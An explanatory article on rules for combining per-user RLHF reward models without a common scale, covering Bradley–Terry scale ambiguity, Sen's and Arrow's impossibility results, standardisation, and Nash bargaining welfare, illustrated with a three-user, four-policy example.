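# Scale-Invariant Rules for Combining Per-User Reward Models

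## What does one user's reward model leave undetermined?

Scale-invariant rules for combining reward models choose one behaviour for an AI system on behalf of many people, without assuming that people's preferences share a common unit. The rules draw on bargaining theory and voting theory, and they apply to AI systems because of how developers train language models. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers show people pairs of responses and record which response each person prefers. They fit a function, called a reward model, that scores responses to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

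The adjusted model is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response or action in each situation. The scoring function is a reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as fitting a single reward model to everybody's comparisons, which already involves a voting rule. The alternative is a per-user reward model, which developers fit to the judgments of one user or one group.

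Learning a separate reward model for each user preserves their disagreements but leaves open how to combine the models. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) first learn a separate reward function for each party, then select one policy for all of them. A provider has to weigh users' rewards against each other if it trains one policy for everyone, but not if it trains a personal policy for each user.

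### From choices to rewards

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r is a user's reward function, and y and y' are two responses to the same prompt, the user picks y with probability

P(y over y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the user is equally likely to pick either. If the reward for y is higher by 1, the user picks y with a probability of 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95 per cent. To fit the model, a developer infers rewards from the user's choices. If a user picks y 73 times in a hundred, the developer infers a gap of about 1, which is the natural logarithm of the odds 73 to 27. With thousands of different responses, the developer can't tally choices for every pair, and instead chooses the parameters of r that make the recorded choices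 as probable as possible.

Adding 100 to every reward changes no predicted choice, because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the slightly stronger result that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt, and warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute utility. A single free constant remains only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any item to any other, a classical result that *ResponseRank* (2025) restates. If a user has compared poems with poems and programs with programs, but never a poem with a program, the data do not determine how the rewards for poems compare with the rewards for programs.

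Multiplying r by a positive number also preserves the ranking of policies. Developers judge a policy by its expected reward, the average of r over the policy's responses, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying r by a positive number c and adding a constant k changes an expected reward of R to cR + k, which keeps the policies in the same order. Conversely, two reward functions that rank all policies the same way differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from a classical theorem about lotteries, which are random choices among outcomes with stated probabilities. The theorem says that a person's preferences over all lotteries determine the value of each outcome only up to a positive multiplier and a constant.

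The scale of the reward r does matter when training includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as it usually does. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Doubling r therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy moves further from the starting model. With a single user, the developer can offset this by halving β.

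### What the fitted scale measures

Doubling r raises the predicted probability that the user chooses the higher-reward option from 73 per cent, for a gap of 1, to 88 per cent, for a gap of 2. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore fixes a number for the scale of a user's rewards, which a ranking alone cannot do, but it is unclear what that number represents.

Suppose a response y is worth v(y) to a user, in a unit comparable across users, and that when choosing, the user perceives v(y) plus a random error of typical size q. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the user picks y over y' with probability sigmoid((v(y) − v(y')) / q). The reward gap fitted to these choices is therefore the real gap divided by q. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that, when noise varies between prompts, multiplying the reward and the noise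 by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot separate the scale of the reward from the scale of the noise.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, care equally about a task, and the better of two responses would save each of them an hour of work. Ana reads both responses to the end and picks the better one 95% of the time. Ben answers on his phone between meetings and picks it 73% of the time. The fitted reward gap between the responses is about 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Adding their rewards then gives Ana's hour about three times the weight of Ben's, only because Ben was distracted.

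Adding users' reward models together would be sound if everybody chose with the same amount of noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume this in *The Sign Estimator*, so they can describe the users whose choices hardly vary as those who care most strongly or have the most informed opinion. The assumption has some basis, since people with much at stake often do take more trouble over their choices, but the choices themselves cannot confirm it. Economists who analyse choice surveys know this problem. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt show with two experiments that reported estimates vary with arbitrary normalisation decisions, and they list published papers that misread such estimates.

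Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces noise with attention. The log-odds of a choice equal an attention multiplier times the true difference in reward, plus a term for defaults such as a liking for familiar formats. A near-even split may then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that they differ a great deal in a way that is hard to notice, as when one of them is fluent and subtly misleading. If a user's attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, only the scale of the fitted rewards is wrong. If attention varies from pair to pair, their order can be wrong as well. In Xing's example, three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a user favours the better one in every pair but judges the pair worth 1 and 0 far more reliably than the others. The fitted rewards rank the response worth 1 highest. No rule for combining users can correct this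 error, because it is already in one user's reward model.

The scale also depends on the amount of data and on how the developer copes with having little of it. If a user picks y over y' every time, the fit keeps improving as the reward gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite and the developer has to add a constraint to keep it finite. (Skalse and colleagues make the general point that a user who never errs reveals only an order. Their theorems show that the sizes of gaps can be recovered from the pattern of mistakes, provided the assumed form of noise is right.) A common constraint is a ridge penalty, which penalizes large rewards. With a penalty of half the squared gap, the fitted gap is 0.40 after one such choice, 1.63 after ten and 3.36 after a hundred, even though the user's preference is equally firm in all three cases.

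Most users supply very few choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward into a part common to the population and a personal deviation, with a ridge penalty on each. On two richer datasets that record who made which choice, PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part brought no reliable gain in predicting held-out choices. In the Community Alignment tests, it did not help to remove the penalty on the personal part or to test only users with 200 or more pairs. The method did recover personal preferences planted in synthetic data, so it can find strong ones. Per-user reward models fitted to real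 choices may still be much rougher than the formulas suggest.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward function for each user from a few comparisons. They found "vastly different scales" across users, which made it harder to train policies on the rewards. Their example compares rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 50 and 0, but both pairs have a gap of 50, so they differ only in their zero point and not in scale.

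Differences in consistency are large too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to identical content, and concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. A small fitted scale is correct for such a person but wrong for Ben, and the two cases can't be told apart from the scale alone. Consistency also varies with opinion. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. If this pattern carries over from ratings to pairwise choices, adding fitted rewards would tilt a shared policy towards the stricter half.

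### Three users and four policies

An example with three users and four policies is enough to show how an arbitrary scale affects a sum, and to test any rule meant to avoid the problem. S is the current model, and A, B and C are policies that could replace it. The numbers are each user's expected rewards.

| | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| User 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
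| User 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | **21** | 20 | 6 |
| Sum with user 1's rewards tripled | **38** | 35 | 20 | 18 |
| Sum with user 1's rewards halved | 13 | 17.5 | **20** | 3 |

The utilitarian sum, the total of all users' rewards, selects B. It selects A if user 1's rewards are tripled and C if they are halved, although user 1 still ranks the policies A, B, S, C and the rewards of users 2 and 3 are unchanged. If user 1's rewards are multiplied by c, the sums are 10c + 8 for A, 7c + 14 for B, 20 for C and 6c for S, so B wins only when c is between 6/7 and 2. If user 1 had chosen slightly less consistently, and the fitted rewards had come out 15 per cent smaller, C would have won.

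The outcome remains sensitive to the multiplier even when its range is limited by hand. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental-health questions, adds a separate slope for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model and limits it to between 0.5 and 2. If user 1's rewards are multiplied by values in that range, C wins at the lower end, B wins in the middle, and A and B tie at the upper end.

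In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding up users' rewards because doubling one user's rewards can change the policy that maximises the total, even though that user's own best policy stays the same and nobody watching the user act could detect the doubling. This ambiguity matters only when a developer serves more than one user.

### Three kinds of invariance

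Shifting the zero of a user's rewards does not change which option has the highest sum. Adding 100 to all of user 1's rewards raises all four sums by 100, so B still wins. Under other rules, a shift can change the result. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the values positive, because one of their rules multiplies the parties' values together. The constant cancels out of every comparison, but they note that a different constant may lead to a different policy. It therefore matters which changes to a user's rewards leave a rule's result unchanged.

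A rule is *scale-invariant* if multiplying any one user's rewards by a positive number never changes the result. For example, tripling User 1's row from 10, 7, 0, 6 to 30, 21, 0, 18 leaves the result the same. Such a rule can still depend on where each user's zero lies, in which case someone has to specify that zero.

A rule is *affine-invariant* if adding a constant to any one user's rewards also leaves the result unchanged. For example, replacing User 1's row with 25, 19, 5, 17, which is double the original plus 5, would not change the result. Alamdari and colleagues want this property because these are exactly the changes that preserve a user's ranking of policies by expected reward.

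An *ordinal* rule uses only each user's ranking of the options, so changing the rewards without changing the rankings doesn't affect its result. For example, User 1's row could become 10, 3, 0, 2. Every ordinal rule is affine-invariant, and every affine-invariant rule is scale-invariant, but neither converse holds.

Ordinal rules discard information that the affine changes preserve. A policy that tosses a fair coin between A and C gives user 1 an expected reward of 5 under both the original row and the row 10, 3, 0, 2. This is less than B's reward of 7 in the original row but more than B's 3 in the second. An ordinal rule applied to A, B, C and S treats these two versions of user 1 alike, but their rankings differ if the coin toss is added as a fifth option.

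## What can a rule use when users share no common scale?

An affine-invariant rule can use more than each user's ranking of the policies, such as user 1's preference for B over a coin toss between A and C. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that this extra information is useless to any rule that compares options strictly two at a time, because such a rule still has to follow one person's preferences.

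### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

Sen built on Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that turn people's rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow showed that with three or more options, a rule must have a dictator if it accepts all combinations of rankings, never produces a cycle, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options using only people's rankings of those two. A dictator is someone whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows. Majority voting has no dictator but can produce cycles. For example, if three people rank three options xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

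Sen replaced the rankings with numerical utilities, which play the part of users' rewards here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the conditions. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule

- ranks them without cycles for every possible set of users' rewards,
- ranks x above y if every user has a higher reward for x,
- ranks x against y using only the users' rewards for x and y (Arrow's independence condition), and
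- is affine-invariant.

Then the rule has a dictator.

The proof is short, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004) write out the algebra in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*. For a user who prefers x to y, with rewards r(x) and r(y), subtracting r(y) from all of the user's rewards and dividing by r(x) − r(y), which is positive, gives rewards of 1 for x and 0 for y. The same method gives 0 and 1 for a user who prefers y, and subtracting r(y) gives 0 and 0 for a user who is indifferent. These changes don't affect the rule's ranking because the rule is affine-invariant. By the independence condition, its ranking of x against y can depend only on these ones and zeros, which show only which option, if either, each user prefers. The rule is therefore ordinal, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

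When such a rule compares A with B, it treats user 1's rewards of 10 for A and 7 for B the same as 10 and 9.99, so it cannot account for how much user 1 would lose by moving from A to B.

In the three-user example, this keeps B from winning if the rule also treats two policies as equally good whenever each user has equal rewards for them, so that a policy's name makes no difference. User 1 prefers A to B, A to C, B to C and S to C, while users 2 and 3 have the opposite preference in each case. After rescaling, the four comparisons are identical, so the rule must decide them the same way. If it follows user 1's preferences, A comes first, and if it follows those of users 2 and 3, C does. It can't treat all four as ties, because A, C and S would then be tied, although every user prefers A to S. B gives each user a reward of 7, but the rule can't use this to identify B as a compromise.

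If users 2 and 3 together prevail over user 1, one of them must be able to prevail alone. A different set of rewards shows this, in which user 1 ranks three options y > z > x, user 2 ranks them x > y > z, and user 3 ranks them z > x > y. Users 2 and 3 both prefer x to y, so the rule puts x above y. If it also puts x above z, user 2 has prevailed against both of the others. Otherwise, it puts z level with or above x, and therefore above y, so user 3 has prevailed against both of the others.

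Roberts (2006) explains the result more intuitively in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Without a common scale, the useful information in one person's rewards is how the differences compare, for example whether the step from x to y is larger than the step from x to z. Any such comparison involves at least three options, but the independence condition prevents the rule from using a third option when it ranks two.

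RLHF researchers sometimes present numerical rewards as the way around Arrow's theorem. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that the theorem led people to replace preference orderings with real numbers. Sen's result implies that a rule meeting Arrow's other conditions benefits from these numbers only if they are comparable between people in some respect.

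### Which condition to give up

Blackorby and Bossert conclude that a reasonable rule needs comparisons between people. If a unit of reward means the same for everyone, a developer can add up the rewards. If reward levels are comparable, so that one user can be called better off than another, the developer can maximise the reward of the worst-off user. But fitted reward models don't allow either comparison, because their scale depends partly on how attentively each user chose and their zero is arbitrary.

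We can also stop requiring the rule to produce a ranking for every set of rewards. Suppose users differ only over how long replies should be, and each likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such users ranks the lengths without cycles. Policies that differ in tone, caution and accuracy at once don't generally line up this way. Dropping the requirement to respect unanimous preferences allows rules that few would want, such as a fixed ranking that ignores everybody. Relaxing the ban on cycles is little better. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict collective preferences have to be consistent, the rule gives every member of some group a veto.

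Arrow's independence condition is easier to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) finds surprisingly little argument for it. Arrow argued that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, but that doesn't justify ignoring preferences about available ones. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore. Arrow's argument is even weaker for reward models, which can score a response whether or not anyone is considering it, although the score may be a poor guide to the user's preferences. A better argument for the condition is that rules that violate it tend to reward strategic voting.

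A developer who gives it up can have a rule that is affine-invariant and has no dictator, but something other than x and y must then affect how the rule ranks x against y. There are several candidates:

- A baseline, such as the current model S. The developer measures each user's gain from the baseline and multiplies the gains together.
- A baseline and an ideal point. The developer divides each user's gain by the largest gain that user could have had, which cancels both the zero and the scale. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from bargaining theory uses these shares.
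- A mean and a standard deviation. The developer expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations above or below that user's average.
- A reference distribution of policies or responses. An option's score for a user is the share of the distribution that the user finds no better.
- A list of options to vote on. Under the Borda count, for example, an option earns a point from each user for every other option it beats.

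In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) face the same choice on electricity grids, where an operator must limit household solar output without knowing what a kilowatt is worth to each household. They describe the product of gains as relaxing Arrow's condition by one reference point and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as relaxing it by two. They prefer the second, partly because the product can give a household a smaller allowance after a grid expansion meant to benefit it.

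### Standardising by mean and spread

Standardising is already common in the training of language models. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the developer subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours majority preferences when users differ. They keep a running mean and standard deviation for each group of users instead, and compute

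(reward − group's mean) / (group's standard deviation + a small constant).

The constant only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score is exactly affine-invariant. Doubling a group's rewards and adding 5 changes the mean in the same way and doubles the standard deviation, so the changes cancel. In their illustration, rewards average about 0.8 for the majority and about 0.3 for a minority, so a response with a reward of 0.5 would count as poor for the majority and good for the minority.

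Their method brought a modest gain on a film-recommendation task, where an eight-billion-parameter model picked the right film out of four 65.8 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent with ordinary GRPO. The model knew which group it was serving, however, so the experiment tests personalisation and not the choice of one policy for everybody. To choose a shared policy, a developer could add up the standardised rewards. In the three-user example, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the listed policies, the totals are:

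| | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four policies listed | 0.49 | **1.29** | 0.98 | −2.77 |
| S left out | −1.42 | 0.32 | **1.10** | – |

B wins if S is on the list and C wins if it isn't, although S has no chance of winning and nobody's rewards for B or C change. Users 2 and 3 strongly dislike S, so leaving it out reduces the standard deviation of their rewards from 3.70 to 2.45, and their preference for C over B counts for more. User 1's standard deviation rises from 3.63 to 4.19, so user 1's preference for B counts for less. Wang and colleagues' method calculates the mean and spread from the rewards for responses the model produced during training, so both depend on which responses it produced.

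### When the zero is known but the scale is not

Sen's theorem assumes that both the scale and the zero of each user's rewards are arbitrary, but sometimes only the scale is. A reward of zero might mean that a reply is of no use to the user, while the sizes of positive rewards can't be compared across users. If all rewards are positive, a developer can then rank policies by the product of the users' rewards. Tripling one user's rewards triples the product for every policy, so the ranking doesn't change. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines this property, scale independence, for positive utilities, and notes that the product has it while the sum and the rule of favouring the worst-off person do not.

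If the zeros in the three-user example are meaningful, the product is 160 for A, 343 for B, and 0 for C and S. Tripling user 1's rewards gives 480, 1,029, 0 and 0, so B still wins. Adding 10 to user 1's rewards gives 320 for A, 833 for B and 1,000 for C, so C wins. With the sum, rescaling one user's rewards can change the winner, but adding a constant to them cannot. Zhong and colleagues note that within the family of welfare functions they consider, only the product is unaffected by individual scales and only the sum is unaffected by individual zeros. Scale also matters in game theory, where the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much selfish behaviour reduces welfare, compares the worst stable outcome of a game with the best possible one. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes this measure if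 welfare is the sum of utilities, but not if it is the product.

The product is nearly the only possibility. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, consider rankings that respect unanimity, change continuously with people's utilities and don't depend on each person's scale. If utilities are never negative, or always positive, every such ranking comes from a weighted product, in which each person's utility is raised to a fixed power of zero or more. Treating everyone alike makes the powers equal. If utilities can also be negative, only dictatorship meets these conditions. The plain product then fails because it ranks rewards of −2 and −3 for two users, whose product is 6, above rewards of 1 each, whose product is 1.

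Zero rewards cause a milder problem. If one user's reward is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other users' rewards, so improving those rewards doesn't make an option rank higher. Weymark and Tsui show that once zeros are allowed, no continuous, scale-independent ranking always places one option above another when it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Some rules that ignore the size of rewards need only a shared zero. One of them, the head-count rule, ranks options by how few users they leave below zero, with a designated user breaking ties. It has no dictator, since the designated user decides only when the counts are equal, but it is crude because it doesn't distinguish a user just below zero from one far below it.

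### Two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

Arrow's independence condition is widely known as "independence of irrelevant alternatives". John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, the source of the rule of multiplying gains, includes a different condition with the same name.

Arrow's condition compares situations where the options are the same but people's preferences differ. In Sen's version, if every user's rewards for x and y are the same in two situations, the rule must rank x and y the same way in both, even if the rewards for other options differ. Nash's condition covers changes in the options while preferences and the baseline stay fixed. If the rule chooses x from a set, it must still choose x when some of the other options become unavailable.

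The confusion may go back to Arrow, who motivated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is natural to imagine the voters' preferences staying the same and only the list of candidates getting shorter. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, though other scholars disagree.

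The product of gains meets Nash's condition but not Arrow's. With S as the baseline, A's product is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and B's is 1 × 7 × 7 = 49, so A ranks higher. If user 1's reward for S were 0 instead of 6, the products would be 160 and 343, and B would rank higher, even though no user's reward for A or B had changed. Removing options other than the winner and the baseline never changes the winner, because the remaining products stay the same. Adding up standardised rewards violates both conditions if the mean and spread come from the options on the list. The switch from B to C after removing S shows this for Nash's condition.

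## How does multiplying gains over a baseline remove the scale?

A user's gain from a policy is the user's reward under that policy minus the user's reward at the baseline. Nash welfare is the product of all users' gains. If R_i(π) is user i's expected reward under policy π, and S is the baseline, the rule picks the policy with the highest

W(π) = (R_1(π) − R_1(S)) × (R_2(π) − R_2(S)) × … × (R_n(π) − R_n(S))

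among the policies that leave every user better off than S. The nth root of W is the geometric mean of the gains, which ranks the policies in the same order.

Suppose a developer replaces user 1's rewards R_1 with cR_1 + k, where c is positive. The constant k appears in both R_1(π) and R_1(S), so it cancels, and user 1's gain from every policy becomes c times as large. The product for every policy also becomes c times as large, so their order stays the same. The rule is therefore affine-invariant. In the three-user example, with the current model S as the baseline, the gains are:

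| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| User 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| User 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Product | **64** | 49 | excluded |
| Product with user 1's rewards tripled | **192** | 147 | excluded |
| Product with user 1's rewards halved | **32** | 24.5 | excluded |

A wins in all three cases, whereas the utilitarian sum selected B, A and C in turn. The rule excludes C because it would leave user 1 worse off than the baseline. It has to exclude losses explicitly, because otherwise a policy with gains of −6, −6 and 10 would score 360 and beat A.

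An appendix by Zhong and colleagues contains both the product of rewards and the product of gains, and only the product of rewards depends on users' zeros. Statements about whether "the product" depends on zeros seem to conflict because they concern different formulas. Adding 10 to all of user 1's rewards made C the winner under the product of rewards, but it leaves user 1's gains at 4, 1 and −6, so the product of gains doesn't change. The result that only the sum is independent of zeros covers rules that use only the users' rewards for the option being scored. It doesn't apply to the product of gains, which also uses their rewards for S.

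Sometimes no policy improves on the baseline for everyone. If B were the current model, A would make users 2 and 3 worse off, C would make user 1 worse off, and no lottery over A, C and S would benefit all three. The developer would have to keep B. The more users there are, the more likely it is that no change benefits them all. If a change has a 99 per cent chance of benefiting each of 500 users, independently, the chance that it benefits all of them is below 1 per cent. A single user who can neither gain nor lose also causes a problem, because every product is then zero. The usual fix is to maximise the number of users who gain, then multiply only their gains.

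### Mixing policies

A lottery over A and B does better than either alone. If the model behaves like A with probability p and like B otherwise, user 1's expected gain is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and the expected gain of users 2 and 3 is 4p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 3p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to maximise:

ln W = ln(1 + 3p) + 2 ln(7 − 3p).

Its slope is 3/(1 + 3p) − 6/(7 − 3p), which is zero when 7 − 3p = 2(1 + 3p), so p = 5/9. User 1 then gains 8/3 and the other two gain 16/3 each. The product is about 75.9, compared with 64 for A. The logarithm is concave (its graph bends downwards), so a lottery that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

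The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let g_i be user i's gain at the best lottery, and h_i the gain from some other policy. Moving a small amount of probability towards the other policy changes ln W in proportion to

(h_1 − g_1)/g_1 + … + (h_n − g_n)/g_n,

and this total cannot be positive, or the move would be an improvement. In words, no alternative policy can bring percentage increases in gains that add up to more than the percentage decreases. This property is proportional fairness, and Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify the logarithm of Nash welfare with the proportional-fairness objective. In the example, moving from the lottery to A raises user 1's gain by 50 per cent and lowers the other two by 25 per cent each, for a total of zero. Moving to B also gives zero, and moving to C gives −150 per cent.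 The condition need not hold when lotteries are unavailable. A is the best single policy, yet moving from A to B costs user 1 only 75 per cent and brings users 2 and 3 an extra 75 per cent each.

These figures are products of expected gains. A developer could instead calculate the product for each outcome of the lottery and average the results, which gives 5/9 × 64 + 4/9 × 49 = 57.3. That is less than A's 64, so there would be no reason to mix. Fan and colleagues prefer to average over outcomes. Their example compares a policy that gives all the reward to one of two users, chosen at random, with a policy that always gives each user slightly less than half. The first policy gives both users a higher expected reward, although each draw leaves one user with nothing.

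Their version is much harder to compute. They prove that finding a policy within some constant factor of the best is NP-hard, even when the environment has no randomness, because an algorithm that could do so would also solve a hard problem about dividing indivisible items. Efficient methods exist for maximizing the product of expected rewards, at least when there are few enough situations to list. For a shared language model, the choice between the two versions depends on how often the developer draws a policy at random. If the developer draws one for each conversation, a user who has hundreds of conversations will get close to the expected gain. If the developer draws once and deploys that policy permanently, user 1 gains either 4 or 1.

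### Nash's axioms

John Nash did not propose the product because it looked fair. He wrote down conditions for a reasonable agreement between two bargainers in 1950 and proved that only the product of gains meets them. The baseline is what each bargainer gets if they fail to agree. The conditions, stated here for any number of users, are:

- *Efficiency*: no available option is better for everyone than the chosen one.
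- *Symmetry*: if swapping the users' names leaves the set of available gains unchanged, they all gain equally.
- *Invariance*: the rule is affine-invariant.
- *Independence*: if the chosen option remains available when others disappear, it is still chosen.

The three-user example illustrates the proof. By invariance, we can divide each user's gains by that user's gain at the best lottery. The lottery then gives everyone a gain of 1, A gives gains of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and B gives 0.375, 1.3125 and 1.3125. The proportional-fairness condition now means that no option's gains add up to more than 3. The available options therefore all belong to a larger set, which contains every combination of gains with a total of 3 or less. This larger set is unchanged if users swap places, so symmetry and efficiency require choosing a gain of 1 for each user. The lottery provides those gains, so by independence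 it is also the choice among the available options.

Each condition excludes rules that the other three would allow. Without efficiency, a rule could always stay at the baseline. Without symmetry, it could raise each user's gain to a different power before multiplying. Without invariance, it could maximise the smallest gain, which would select A. Without independence, it could be the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

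The proof uses lotteries to fill in the options between A and B. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) gives a proof without lotteries, using continuity and a stricter form of independence for rules that may select several options. Together with efficiency, these two conditions imply that the choices follow a single ranking of all possible lists of gains. Multiplying one user's gains by c adds ln c to their logarithms, and by invariance this cannot change the ranking. Only a weighted sum of the logarithms has this property, so the result is again a weighted product of gains, with equal weights if the rule treats all users alike.

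Independence is the most disputed condition. If C disappears, users 2 and 3 lose their favourite policy, but the rule still selects the same lottery of A and B. The economist William Thomson asked why a compromise should not move against someone when the options change mostly to that person's disadvantage. Nakada and Nakamura object to a different part of the stricter condition, the requirement that a new option displace both or neither of two chosen options. Suppose a rule selects both an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total because it can't compare them. If a better equal outcome becomes available, it should replace only the first equal outcome. Their weaker conditions allow rules that reject an option only if another beats it under each of several weightings of the users. In the example, A beats B whenever user 1's weight is above about 29 per cent, with the rest split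 equally between the other two. A developer considering weights from 25 to 45 per cent for user 1 would therefore keep both policies.

Nash's theorem is about choosing one option. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proved a version about ranking all the options, with a baseline that is worse for everybody than any option being ranked. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) lists the theorem's axioms as Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity and continuity. The utilitarian sum meets all four if the users' rewards are given as numbers. Kaneko and Nakamura exclude it by starting from people's preferences over lotteries, because those preferences have no unit in which to add them. Their independence condition is also weaker than Arrow's, since it lets the ranking of two options depend on how people compare them with the baseline.

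### What the choices must reveal

Computing the product requires knowing which gains and losses occur together in the same person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with a response worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but for a pair of users with one from each half, the product is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. To choose between them, a developer has to know which response each user prefers and how strongly.

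One comparison per person does not provide this, however many people answer. Two responses each get half the choices if everybody is indifferent and picks at random, but also if half the users strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Asking each person twice separates the two cases, because people give the same answer about half the time in the indifferent population and nearly always in the divided one. Halpern and colleagues report two studies of models in which rewards are linear in known features. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of user in the population and how common each type is. A developer can then maximise the product, or any other welfare function, if the data record which answers came from the same person. These results assume an unlimited number of people, so they do not show how many a developer would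 need to ask.

### Maximising the product of learned rewards

Zhong and colleagues, who published a first version of their study in March 2024 and revised it in 2026, work out how accurate the method is with limited data. They consider M parties, each of which is one person or a group with lasting preferences, and n recorded comparisons from each. Party m's reward for a response a to a prompt s is

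R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀.

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d features, for example the numbers that a pretrained language model computes just before its final layer, and θ_m contains the weight that party m gives to each feature. The constant C₀ keeps rewards positive and replaces a measured baseline. They assume that all the parties' weights lie in a common r-dimensional space, where r is much smaller than d. This means θ_m = Uα_m, where the matrix U is the same for every party and α_m is a list of r numbers for party m. Every party's comparisons then help to find U, and a party's own comparisons have to determine only r numbers instead of d.

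The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit U and every α_m together to the recorded choices, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. For each party, form a confidence set of all the weights that lie within a distance Γ of the fitted ones. The distance counts errors more heavily in directions where the party's comparisons varied more.
3. Score each policy by the lowest geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards that any combination of weights from these sets would give.
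4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step guards against a policy that looks good only because the data on its responses are thin. The distance is

Γ = K √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where K is a constant and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times C\*Γ. The coefficient C\* is large if the comparisons contain little information about the responses that the best policy would give. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of C\*√(r/n), so with many parties their bound is too large by a factor of about √r at most.

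Maximising the sum or the smallest reward instead of the product gives a bound of the same form, so on this analysis a developer has no statistical reason to avoid the product. The policy is also approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy can raise one party's reward by more than a small fraction without lowering another's, although the bound on that fraction is proportional to the number of parties.

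The assumptions are demanding. Every party must answer honestly and according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer must know which party made each choice. The parties' preferences must differ enough to reveal all r shared dimensions, and the compared responses must vary in every feature. The guarantee covers only policies that always give the same response to a prompt, so it excludes lotteries such as the one between A and B. Most restrictively, n must be much larger than d, even though the parties share U. A language model often has thousands of features, so each party would have to supply many thousands of comparisons. An organisation or a large group of users might manage this, but an ordinary user will not. Park and colleagues suggest grouping users with similar preferences and learning one reward model per group when individuals supply too little data.

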